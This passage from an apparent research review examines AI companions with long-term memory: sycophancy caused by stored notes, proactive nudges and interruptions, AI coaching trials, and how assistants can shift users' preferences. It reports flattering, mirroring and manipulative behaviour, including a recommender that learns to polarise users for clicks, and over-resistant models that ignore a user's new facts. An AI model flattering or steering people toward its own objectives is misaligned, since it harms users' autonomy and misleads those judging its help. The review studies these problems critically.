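A note can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark contains 500 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 notes about an invented user. In 200 cases, the model should ignore notes from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. In another 200, the model should give an objective answer despite the user's stored beliefs or self-image, and the median failure rate was 97.8%. The last 100 require the model to use its notes, and the median failure rate was 16.5%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two kinds of case, at 4% for irrelevant notes and 59% for stored beliefs.

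These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and on the first 400 cases a model failed if any one of three answers was bad. Removing the notes cut the sycophancy failures substantially, so the notes did contribute. A model can also be good at using notes when it needs them and still let them influence answers they shouldn't. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the cases where it needed its notes, but failed every case involving stored beliefs.

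*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with no memory and with four kinds of memory system. Its 1,700 questions cover irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory, but about half the questions concern repetition, so the sycophancy results are more informative here. With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51.

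The memory systems often retrieved notes even when none were relevant. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weighting that controls how much a model draws on each part of its input. After they adjusted for length, the notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This is consistent with the notes causing the bad answers, but does not prove it. The more elaborate systems, which build a profile of the user, tended to do worse than a simple search through past text.

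### Giving advice and holding a position

Personal information does not always weaken a model's judgement. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured tone separately from independence of judgement. Nine models answered the same prompts with and without a description of an invented user, which gave details such as age, education, employment and personality. Another model compared each pair of answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

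On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 70.0%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. Information about the person apparently made the models more likely to question how that person had described the situation. In 250 accounts of personal conflicts where the user was at fault, the personalised answers were again more validating but no more likely to excuse the user.

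Debates showed the opposite effect. When a user agreed or disagreed with a model's argument on a public issue, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, since an adviser is expected to diagnose and a peer is expected to get along. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not give models the same task in both roles. A companion often has to play both roles, as when the claims handler asks for advice, dislikes it and starts to argue.

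Kelley and Riedl also ran a longer test with a single Qwen model. One copy defended either a debating position or a simulated user's long-term goal, while another copy pushed back for ten rounds. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on. Rebuttals built on the user's supposed personal experience made a significant difference, but a description of the user alone did not. People naturally argue with a companion this way, for example by saying "you don't know what my Mondays are like".

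The results may differ because of what the personal information contained. Kelley and Riedl gave models descriptions of personal traits without instructions on how to use them, and these did not consistently make the models more sycophantic on factual questions. The notes in MIST often stated the belief that would lead to a wrong answer, while Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise. A companion that stores someone's age and job may therefore be less of a concern than one that stores their beliefs.

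### Attempts to repair memory

Researchers have tried changing what systems save, what they retrieve and what they tell the model about its notes. The table gives the main results and the size of each trade-off, but it can't be used to rank the fixes because the studies used different measures.

| Fix | Sycophancy or reliance on the user's claim | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that notes may be opinions (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
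| Include the assistant's replies in extraction (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall rose to 75.2% |
| Store a summary of both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rose to 75.7% |
| Retrieve only notes very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 88% to 14% | Failures to use needed notes rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have another model select the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost no change | Failures to use needed notes rose from 19% to 27% |
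| Firmly instruct the assistant not to save the claim (Mao and colleagues) | 35.3% to 29.3% | Not measured |

Summaries worked best in MIST, but Bensal and colleagues do not recommend replacing extraction with them in real products. Their summarizer could not update an old summary, so contradictions would accumulate over time. When the assistant's replies were included, Mem0 often recorded the assistant's correction as another of the user's beliefs.

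Strict filtering reduced sycophancy mostly by making the system forget. General warnings can also make memory less useful. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy on questions that called for personalisation dropped by 13 to 21 points. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing notes after retrieval, and found that the larger improvements usually came with worse recall. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success using an automatically refined prompt to tell the model to judge the relevance of each note and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

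Users can't reliably fix the problem by telling the assistant they have changed their minds. When Mao and colleagues tested Hermes-Agent with new questions on the same subject, taking back a claim in conversation lowered later reliance on it only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the assistant to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%. Even then, about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes, so an assistant's assurance that it has forgotten something may be wrong.

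*Memadapter* (2026) points out that a correct and relevant memory can still produce sycophancy, so deleting false notes would not be enough either. The note "User has been unhappy at work since January" may be true of the claims handler, but it could still bias every answer about her career.

### What a year might change

None of these studies followed one person for a year. Jain and colleagues studied real users, but only for two weeks, and they built the profiles with a simple method because companies do not open their memory features to outside researchers. The other tests used invented users, and many involved only one or two short chats or about ten notes.

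Over a year, a companion would collect far more notes, many of them out of date. Its answers would also affect what the user wrote next, and the software would turn some of that into new notes. If the companion encouraged the claims handler to see her job as hopeless, she might describe it that way the following week, which would seem to confirm the original note. The tests described here fix the user's side in advance or score separate questions, so they cannot detect this feedback loop. Jain and colleagues expect mirroring to grow stronger over longer periods, but they have not tested this.

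### Personalisation without mirroring

In Zewe's MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Shomik Jain says that the boundary between personalisation and sycophancy "is not a fine line". A companion can adapt to someone's circumstances and preferred tone without adopting their conclusions. It should take into account the claims handler's savings and notice period, but treat her January remark that insurance is a dead end mainly as a sign of how she felt at the time.

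Better notes would preserve that difference by recording who said what and when, including the companion's counterpoint. One might read, "In January, after a bad day, she said she wanted to leave insurance. The companion reminded her that she had enjoyed training a colleague." The MIST results for Zep and for summaries suggest that keeping the assistant's side of the conversation helps, although nobody has tested such notes with a real user over many months.

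Jain and colleagues suggest showing people which stored details shaped an answer and letting them control the amount of personalisation. They also propose that a model could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one written without any context. If the two answers gave the claims handler different advice, the companion should be able to name the fact responsible. Her three months' notice would be a good reason for the change, but her apparent wish to hear that she should go would not. The comparison would miss any bias that both answers share, which is a serious limitation for a model like GPT 4.1 Mini, whose answers were sycophantic 73% of the time without any information about the user.

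## How coaching, nudging and interrupting become steering

In the examples so far, the claims handler has usually written first and the companion has answered. A companion with months of notes could also act without waiting for her to write. It might coach her towards a goal she has set, nudge her when she hasn't asked for anything, or interrupt something she is already doing.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) counts a system as a coach when it goes beyond factual answers and helps someone clarify goals, reflect, plan or change a habit. If the claims handler asks for help reaching a decision by the end of June, and the companion asks each week what she has found out, it is coaching her. It begins to steer her if it replaces her goal of deciding with the goal of leaving.

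A nudge she didn't ask for has no such mandate. For example, the companion might tell her on a Sunday evening that three nearby firms are hiring. She can easily ignore the message, but the companion chose the subject and the timing, and she doesn't know what else it could have mentioned.

An interruption comes after the person has started to act. Suppose a woman finishes a resignation email at eleven at night and presses send, and her companion holds the message and asks whether she would rather look at it in the morning. This could be the most useful thing it ever does for her. It is also the most intrusive, because she has already made a choice, and even a short delay can determine whether she resigns.

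### The guardian angel design

*Design Sketches* (January 2026), a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "guardian angel" that could coach, nudge and interrupt. It would run on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and speak up when they were about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or contrary to their stated values.

The system first gathers context from recent keystrokes and messages, changes to documents, the names of recipients, the calendar and earlier commitments. It keeps this on the person's own device where possible. For the resignation email, it might find that the claims handler had an appraisal that afternoon and that in March she had promised her husband they would talk about the mortgage before she resigned.

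The detectors come next. They are classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Some check for common kinds of mistake, such as legal, financial, privacy or interpersonal mistakes. Others check for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness, hurry or emotional upset, in which a person may not be fit to decide. So the same email might trigger a warning at eleven at night but not at ten in the morning.

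The system's response depends on how serious the problem looks. It may do nothing, show a faint visual cue that the user can expand, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. It can optionally alert a trusted person. It also offers easy alternatives, such as rewriting the message, postponing it or getting a second opinion, and the user can argue with it if none of them suits.

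All of this aims at later endorsement, the person's approval after time to reflect. For a related tool that recommends things to read and watch, Forethought suggests asking people a few days later what was worth their time. A guardian angel could ask the claims handler the following week whether she was glad of the delay. Her answer would be far better evidence than a thumbs-up at eleven at night, though she would have to guess what would have happened if she had sent the email right away. Her approval is also weaker evidence if the system has changed what she approves of, a problem that has been studied mathematically.

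Forethought warns of closely related tools, which it calls "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. The two kinds of tool would share most of their components. For example, a detector that identifies when someone is too tired to decide well could also be used to find moments when they are too tired to refuse. Forethought also expects some people to find guardian angels paternalistic, and suggests presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes. That might make people more willing to install one, but it would not make the system less paternalistic.

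Forethought thinks that nothing in the design is obviously beyond current technology, although making it reliable would take a major software project. Even a well-meant version could drift into steering through its guesses about values, its false alarms, its measure of success or its operator's commercial aims.

### Guessing at someone's values

The guardian angel is supposed to compare actions with the user's stated values. But people state few of their values, and rarely in terms that cover the email on the screen, so the system has to infer the rest. For the claims handler, it would draw on about eighty conversations, most of them from bad evenings.

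Suppose she said in March that she would stay until the mortgage was settled. In June her manager offers her a job as team leader, and she starts writing to accept. The system's notes describe her as wanting to leave, so it warns her that accepting doesn't fit her values. The system has put its guess ahead of what she said. Because the warning refers to her values, she may mistake the system's opinion for a reminder.

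A model can even adapt its answers to someone without having a good idea of who they are. In Jain and colleagues' study of students' conversations, some users noticed a difference between political explanations written with and without their history, even when the model could not accurately summarise their politics. The researchers suggest that models either become inconsistent in long contexts or tailor their answers without any relevant information. Neither would justify interrupting someone. A companion could reduce the problem by quoting the statement it relies on, with its date, and asking about everything else.

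### Twenty-two interruptions a day

Most of what people do is harmless, so even a good detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose a guardian angel can see 200 of a person's actions each day, such as messages and payments, and the person would regret 1% of them. Suppose its detector is right 90% of the time for both regrettable and harmless actions.

Regrettable actions flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

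Harmless actions flagged: 198 × 0.1 = 19.8

Share of interruptions that are warranted: 1.8 / (1.8 + 19.8) ≈ 8%

The person gets about 22 interruptions a day, and about 2 are warranted. If the detector were right 99% of the time, the person would get about 4 a day, half of them warranted. The detector would have to be right 99.9% of the time for nine in ten interruptions to be warranted.

Forethought expects that people will not tolerate a guardian angel until it is highly reliable, because it would annoy them. But if the claims handler puts up with the false alarms and gives way to a quarter of all interruptions, she avoids a regrettable action roughly every two days and drops about five harmless ones every day. If the detector flags blunt messages more often than meek ones, she would gradually become meeker at work, although neither she nor the designers chose that. If she instead learns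 to dismiss every warning, she will also dismiss the one about the resignation.

Graded responses help somewhat, since most of the 22 could be faint cues, but a faint cue is also less likely to stop her from sending the email. The designers could also make the detector more cautious. If it flagged only 1% of harmless actions but caught only half of the regrettable ones, it would interrupt her three times a day, and one of those interruptions would be warranted.

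Narrowing the task may work better. One of Forethought's suggested starting projects is a guard for heated emails. Suppose the claims handler writes ten angry emails in a month and would regret two of them. The original 90% detector would then interrupt her two or three times a month, and about 70% of those interruptions would be warranted. The detector is no more accurate, but a larger share of the actions it checks are regrettable. Real systems would be harder to assess because nobody knows how many of their actions a person would come to regret.

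### Counting accepted nudges

Software can record at once when someone clicks to accept a suggestion. Finding out whether they later endorse the suggestion takes days, and many people won't bother to say. A company will therefore be tempted to measure success by how many suggestions people accept. *Proactive Computing* (2026) describes the goal as maximising "appropriate and accepted interventions", but software can count acceptances far more easily than it can judge what was appropriate.

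Suppose the claims handler agrees nine times in ten when the companion suggests a short walk, but only one time in ten when it suggests talking to her husband about the mortgage. A system that learns from which suggestions she accepts will suggest walks more often than that conversation. It may also learn to make refusing awkward, for example by showing a large "yes" button and a small grey "no" link, or by wording the question so that refusing feels ungrateful.

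Timing creates a similar problem. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week trial of ComPeer, a chatbot that offers peer support without being asked. Its 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when the timing seemed appropriate to them, such as just after they had expressed frustration, as when it didn't, such as in the middle of a task. Waiting for a good moment is considerate, but frustration is close to what Forethought calls a hot state, so a system that learns from which suggestions people accept could learn to make them when people are least able to judge them.

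In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional programmers used an assistant that volunteered suggestions for improving their code. It intervened 229 times over five days. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came after they had committed finished work, but dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had rejected an AI edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested. Kuo and colleagues take the shorter time as a sign that the suggestions fitted the programmers' thinking better, but it could also mean that the programmers examined them less carefully.

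High acceptance may also hide a loss of autonomy. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) studied students' acceptance of an AI tutor that follows their work and offers unprompted help. Students were more accepting of the tutor if they expected its help to adapt to them, and less accepting if they expected the help to be annoying. Their ratings of the tutor's effect on autonomy had no clear association with acceptance. The students may still have cared about autonomy, but a company could not tell that from acceptance alone.

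### The operator's own aims

A guardian angel that can interrupt its user to prevent a mistake can interrupt them just as easily to sell something. Forethought notes that platforms funded by advertising earn more when people consume more, and so reward whatever keeps people using them. A guardian angel would have much more information about its user than a social media feed has, and would have permission to interrupt. The claims handler could not tell whether a recruitment agency had paid for the Sunday message about firms that were hiring.

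Useful help and advertising can be hard to separate, because a shop may have paid for a discount alert that someone wants. In a trial of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that offers help as people go about their day, the 20 participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times, discounts and price comparisons. They often saw general offers of help as unnecessary interruptions.

Replacing advertising with subscriptions would remove one conflict of interest but leave another, because the operator still earns more if customers feel unable to manage without the product. Frequent warnings about mistakes could encourage that feeling. Companion apps already send unprompted messages that bring people back to the app.

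### The dispute over nudging

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly by arguing that somebody always has to arrange the options. A canteen must put some food at eye level, so it may as well put fruit there.

This defence works fairly well for the way a companion answers a question. The answer has to start somewhere, and whether it starts with the mortgage or the bad appraisal will have some influence. The defence is weaker when the companion takes the initiative, because a companion can stay silent on a Sunday evening, whereas a canteen has to put its food somewhere. Silence has effects too, so unasked nudges may still be justified, but the designer needs a better reason for them than that influence is unavoidable.

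Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, argued in 2017 that data-driven systems had created a more powerful form of nudge, the "hypernudge". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes such a system as one that keeps updating and personalising what a person sees, in real time, and can shape their behaviour without their realising it. Everyone who uses a canteen can see where the fruit is and complain about it, but only the claims handler sees her companion's messages, which it may have chosen because similar ones worked on her before. Her freedom to ignore a nudge protects her much less if she doesn't notice it.

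A defender of nudging can reply that personal nudges are often better. A general warning against resigning would be useless to someone with another job lined up, whereas reminding the claims handler of her own notice period could save her three months' pay. A system can also be open about its nudges, for example by telling her that it is bringing up the mortgage because she asked it to in March. Openness addresses part of Yeung's objection, but it helps less when someone gets 22 such explanations a day and stops reading them. Explaining one message also does not reveal a pattern across fifty.

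The case for interrupting someone is strongest when they have consented in advance. If the claims handler tells the companion while she is calm to hold any resignation letter she writes after ten at night, the later interruption carries out her own instruction. But she may then order it at eleven to send the letter anyway. If the companion obeys, the arrangement achieves little, and if it refuses, it overrides an adult's decision about her own job. She could settle this beforehand by choosing a fixed delay, perhaps until eight the next morning, after which the companion sends the letter unless she cancels it, so that it doesn't have to decide which of her wishes is the real one.

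### Trials of AI coaches

Coaching avoids some of these difficulties because the user has asked for it and named a goal. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu et al., 2025) began with interviews of 11 sleep, fitness and life coaches with 4 to 46 years of experience. The coaches said they try to understand a client's purpose, constraints and earlier attempts before recommending anything. They help clients find their own solutions, then ask for feedback and revise their advice.

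The Google researchers built five coaches on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was directive and readily gave advice, two were interrogative and mostly asked questions, and two were facilitative, guiding people towards their own solutions while still making timely recommendations. Thirty-one users each talked to all five about everyday problems, producing 155 conversations. Most users (67.7%) liked a facilitative coach best, and the interrogative ones ranked lowest. One user complained that an interrogative coach had strayed so far that "I had to bring it back".

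Users were less satisfied with coaches that helped them explore the motivation behind their goal, although understanding motivation was one of the experts' main recommendations. Srinivas and colleagues suspect this was because one of the least popular coaches asked about motivation a lot. Even so, a company that trained its coach on satisfaction scores might train it to stop asking about motivation, which good coaches consider essential. An AI judge would not reliably catch this mistake, because its ratings of motivational skill had almost no relation to the experts' ratings.

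Each session lasted only an hour and a half, so the study could not show whether anyone slept better or changed a habit. *Bloom* (2025) reports a longer test in which 54 people used a physical activity app for four weeks, with or without an AI coach. Those with the coach came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for their health, but data from their wearable devices did not show that they were clearly more active than the others. The researchers suggest that this change in outlook might help people keep up a habit in the long run, but four weeks is too short to confirm it.

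Potel and Kumashiro found a similar pattern when they reviewed research on coaching chatbots in education and health. People generally liked the chatbots, which could improve motivation in the short term, but the evidence for lasting benefits was inconsistent. Hardly any studies tested general assistants such as ChatGPT as coaches. The review also cites research on human coaching in which support for clients' autonomy predicted success, but their satisfaction with the relationship did not. If the same holds for AI, a companion could be popular for years without helping its users reach their goals.

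### How experts hold back

Coaches and counsellors learn to restrain their urge to give advice. Ordinary assistants tend to offer solutions first, so Srinivas and colleagues needed only a simple prompt to create their directive coach. To make the model facilitative, they had to add separate steps that decided when to recommend something and when to end the conversation.

Motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure whether to change a habit, provides a stricter test. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should acknowledge the client's view and respect their right to choose, while keeping the possibility of change open. A counsellor can fail by giving in and dropping the subject, or by confronting the client with arguments and orders.

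*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested how three small open models responded when clients resisted. Another language model judged the replies.

| Model | Confronted the client | Gave in | Respected the client and kept change in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 55% |

The remaining replies failed in both respects. The sampling settings produced more failures than usual, and with more predictable settings, Qwen3-8B handled 85% of cases well. Still, all three models were much more likely to push too hard than to give in, which is surprising for systems with a reputation for agreeing.

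Chen and colleagues then trained the models to avoid confrontation. In blind comparisons, the judge rated the retrained models as better focused on the goal than the originals only 38–40% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Two of the three models became better at respecting the client. In one example, a client says he drinks five or six beers, but over a whole evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about it, while the retrained model tells him he has a good point and drops the concern.

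A written instruction on how to handle resistance worked better than training. The AI judge preferred the instructed Qwen3-8B to the original 81% of the time for respecting the client, and found no significant loss of persistence. These results depend heavily on that judge. Three people with counselling training often disagreed with one another about individual replies, although their majority agreed with the judge in over 70% of the comparisons they could decide.

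Other studies report better results. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with suitable prompts could match trained therapists, and in some respects exceed them, on transcripts of real sessions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* found that models trained for this kind of counselling almost never confronted clients. But these models gave much more information than human counsellors and offered slightly fewer complex reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client means and adds some insight.

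Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, had a version of GPT-4o write a reply at 3,706 points in recorded sessions. Its replies were usually appropriate but much longer than the therapists'. Where the two differed most, the therapists tended to ask a direct follow-up question or end the session, while the model sympathised and kept the conversation going. An AI companion with that habit might comfort the claims handler for months without asking what she plans to do. The clients never heard the model's replies, so the study cannot show what effect those replies would have had.

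Chen and colleagues point out that a counsellor may keep returning to a goal because the client chose it, and they do not assume their results apply when a system imposes the goal. If the claims handler had asked for help with her drinking, a companion would have good reason to bring it up again after she changed the subject, but the same persistence would be steering if the companion had decided for itself that she drank too much.

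### Telling a model to push back

Instructing a companion to push back more is the obvious way to reduce sycophancy, but one danger is that it will also resist when the user is right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. On half the questions, the model had been wrong and the claim was correct.

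Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so its lower rate of agreeing with the user may not mean it is less sycophantic. Instructions to resist users' suggestions also made models less willing to accept good evidence from other sources, though the instructions mentioned only the user. The two declines were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the most advanced models.

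*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that reducing sycophancy, whether through training or while a model is answering, often makes the model less likely to update when it should. The two behaviours appear to rely on overlapping parts of the network. But the trade-off may depend on how much the model can write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that reducing one behaviour also reduces the other when a model cannot finish its reasoning. With enough room to reason, one can be reduced without reducing the other, and pushback leads models to correct their own errors more often than to abandon right answers. A companion that thinks before it replies may therefore avoid much of the problem.

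Personal matters are harder than multiple-choice questions because the user is often the only witness. Suppose the claims handler reports in May that her manager has apologised and given her a lighter workload. A companion instructed to resist pressure might treat this as an excuse for staying and keep arguing from its January notes. It would score well on a sycophancy test, but the claims handler, who has the most information, would have lost influence over the advice.

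An instruction to push back also doesn't specify what to push for. On a factual question, the model can at least aim for the right answer. Whether someone should resign has no established right answer, so the model may argue for whatever its training inclines it to favour, or oppose whatever she said last. The three models in the motivational interviewing study already confronted clients more often than they gave in, and firmer instructions could make such models worse. Chen and colleagues did not see this when they trained the models against giving in. The training changed very little because the models already rarely gave in. A more useful instruction would tell the companion to change its advice in response to new facts but not to repetition or annoyance. The instruction could also tell the companion to raise a missing consideration once and then leave the decision to her.

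### An AI that imitates its user

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposes replacing the adviser with a copy of the person being advised. A guardian angel is a language model that learns to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences from their emails, chats and other writing. It would keep learning through updates to the model itself instead of stored notes, and would ask the person whenever it was unsure. The person would decide what was worth doing, and the model would do much of the work and screen incoming messages for manipulation.

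Gwern has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to develop the idea, so he has a commercial interest in its success. In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype based on his own writings, including more than a million chat messages. The essay gives no results from the prototype.

The plan responds to all four kinds of drift. The model would ask about values when it could not infer them. Gwern counts every demand on the user's attention as a drawback, and wants the questions to decline over time to a few hard ones a day. He rejects engagement as a goal, though his proposed measures include how often the user endorses the model's work, which could reward easy suggestions. He would charge for subscriptions, initially to people who could afford $1,000 a month. He also insists that the system must not guide its user in any way that doesn't derive from the user.

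An accurate copy of the claims handler would have its own drawbacks. It would share her blind spots, so it could not easily give her a second opinion. It would also have learned from her writing, much of it done late at night. Gwern wants the copy to help people develop their ideals, but it can't learn from imitation alone which of her habits she hopes to outgrow.

Gwern argues that such a system doesn't have to solve the general problem of value drift, in which an AI's values gradually change. It only has to keep drift "slow and subtle enough to not matter too much within a single human lifetime". When in doubt, he writes, "you just ask your principal", meaning the user.

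Whether slow drift is tolerable depends on whether the shifts go in the same direction. Suppose the system asks three questions a day, and each exchange shifts the claims handler's outlook by a thousandth of the distance to a position she would reject today. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and after fifty years she will typically have moved less than a quarter of that distance. If they all go the same way, she will cover the whole distance in about eleven months. These numbers are invented, but a model that learned from the same archive of bad evenings could easily keep shifting her outlook in one direction.

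Asking the claims handler questions can correct the copy if it has drifted away from her. But if she has drifted towards the copy, her answers will match it and won't reveal the change. The questions may also contribute to her drift, because whoever chooses them influences what she thinks about. Being asked every week whether her job still suits her could unsettle her even if each question were neutral.

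Slow changes are also the hardest for a person to notice. Gwern's design could help, since it keeps a permanent, dated log of what the user has said. The claims handler could answer the same questions a year apart and compare her answers. She would still have to judge whether the system had changed her mind or she had simply learned something. Comparing many users with similar people who did not have the system would give better evidence. It could also reveal a small shift shared by many people, which might matter a great deal to a society even if no single user minded it.

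## What happens when an assistant can change the preferences it serves

If the claims handler's outlook has drifted towards her companion's, her satisfaction no longer shows that the companion has served her well. The same problem affects any assistant that aims to satisfy a person's preferences, because months of conversation can change those preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that a relationship with an AI shapes both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it.

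Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. They write θₜ for a person's state of mind at time t, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the situation is sₜ and the assistant takes action aₜ, the next situation and the next state of mind both depend on all three:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

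A person in state of mind θ gives each action a score. The assistant should maximize the total score over time, but nobody can calculate that total without first choosing which θ to use for scoring.

In one example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate the next one at +100. No policy is best by both his current preferences and the ones he would have afterward, so the assistant's designer has to choose which preferences to use.

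### Whose preferences should judge the result

Suppose the designer has the assistant judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him one, and even push him back if he begins to have doubts. By June, the claims handler had decided to stay after her manager apologised, but a companion that served only her January preferences would likewise still be helping her to leave.

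Serving people's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry.

Under current preferences, Bob scores each moment by the preferences he has then. The first conspiracy theory scores -100, but the next two score 100 each, so converting him is worthwhile by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change them. A companion that plans over months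 could therefore have reasons to influence its user that a companion planning over one evening would not.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed that a recommender system can learn user tampering, which means changing a user's opinions because the changed opinions will lead to more clicks later. Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make people more partisan.

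The system first tested which way a user leaned. It then showed left-leaning users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before returning to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. A simple strategy that mostly avoided this manipulation earned similar rewards, yet repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy. Because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, the result shows what a system can learn when it has the opportunity, but provides little evidence of how easily real opinions change.

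Making a system plan less far ahead would remove some of these incentives, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will therefore keep using clickbait.

The third option is to judge outcomes by the person's final preferences. People often understand a decision better afterwards, so later endorsement seems a good aim for a guardian angel. But if only Bob's final preferences count, there is no penalty for converting him, because his earlier objections are ignored. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is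 truly satisfied.

They argue that the usual training on human feedback resembles this third option, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer can therefore win by changing the rater's mind, with either evidence or flattery.

Finally, the designer could use the preferences the person would have had without the assistant. This removes much of the incentive to convert Bob, but it also gives up on helping people improve on the course they were already taking, which may be why they sought help. It is also difficult in practice, because nobody can observe what the claims handler would have wanted by June without her companion. She might have talked to her husband, a different chatbot, or nobody.

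Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that forbids the assistant from altering the natural course of a person's preferences. In most of their examples, the assistant can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. They conclude that every objective they considered either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Removing the incentive to influence

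Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to use the no-assistant baseline in training. They classify preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, because it is hard to specify which preferences are desirable, and deliberately changing them can easily do harm. They calculate the assistant's score as if the person's preferences had followed their natural course, so changing those preferences does not raise the score.

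The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take a long path for 1 point, or push a bystander into a river and take a shortcut for 10 points. An ordinary agent pushes the bystander. With the new objective, the agent takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the bystander were still in the way.

This removes the incentive but not all of the influence. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues found that the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. A companion with no incentive to influence the claims handler's decision could have a similar effect. If it always responds well when she complains about work, she may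 spend more evenings thinking about what is wrong with her job.

### Two invented examples of drift

Two calculations with invented numbers show how small weekly influences could add up. The claims handler's lean is a number from 0 (certain to stay) to 1 (certain to leave). She starts at 0.55, slightly in favour of leaving.

In the first example, the companion affirms her lean once a week, and each affirmation closes 10% of the gap between her lean and certainty:

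lean after n weeks = 1 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ

Her lean rises to about 0.60 after one week, 0.70 after four and 0.87 after twelve, even though she has learned nothing new about her job, her savings or her chances elsewhere.

In the second example, the companion has a slight bias towards staying, perhaps as an accident of training. Each week it moves her 3% of the remaining distance towards certainty that she should stay:

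lean after n weeks = 0.55 × 0.97ⁿ

The first push takes her only from 0.55 to about 0.53, which she would hardly notice. By week 4 she is at 0.49 and slightly favours staying. After a year she is at about 0.11.

If a researcher asks her whether she approves of the outcome, she will say yes in both cases, glad to be leaving in the first and glad she stayed in the second. Researchers therefore cannot detect steering from her later approval alone, because the influence that produced her choice also produced her approval. Only the second outcome conflicts with her original preferences, even though the companion gave her no new reason in either case. Comparing her views with those she would likely have held without the companion could reveal both drifts, if anyone could establish what those views would have been.

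*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives become part of a user's preferences through long interaction. The second example fits this term, and by the end of the year, a companion that simply did what she asked would be helping her to stay.

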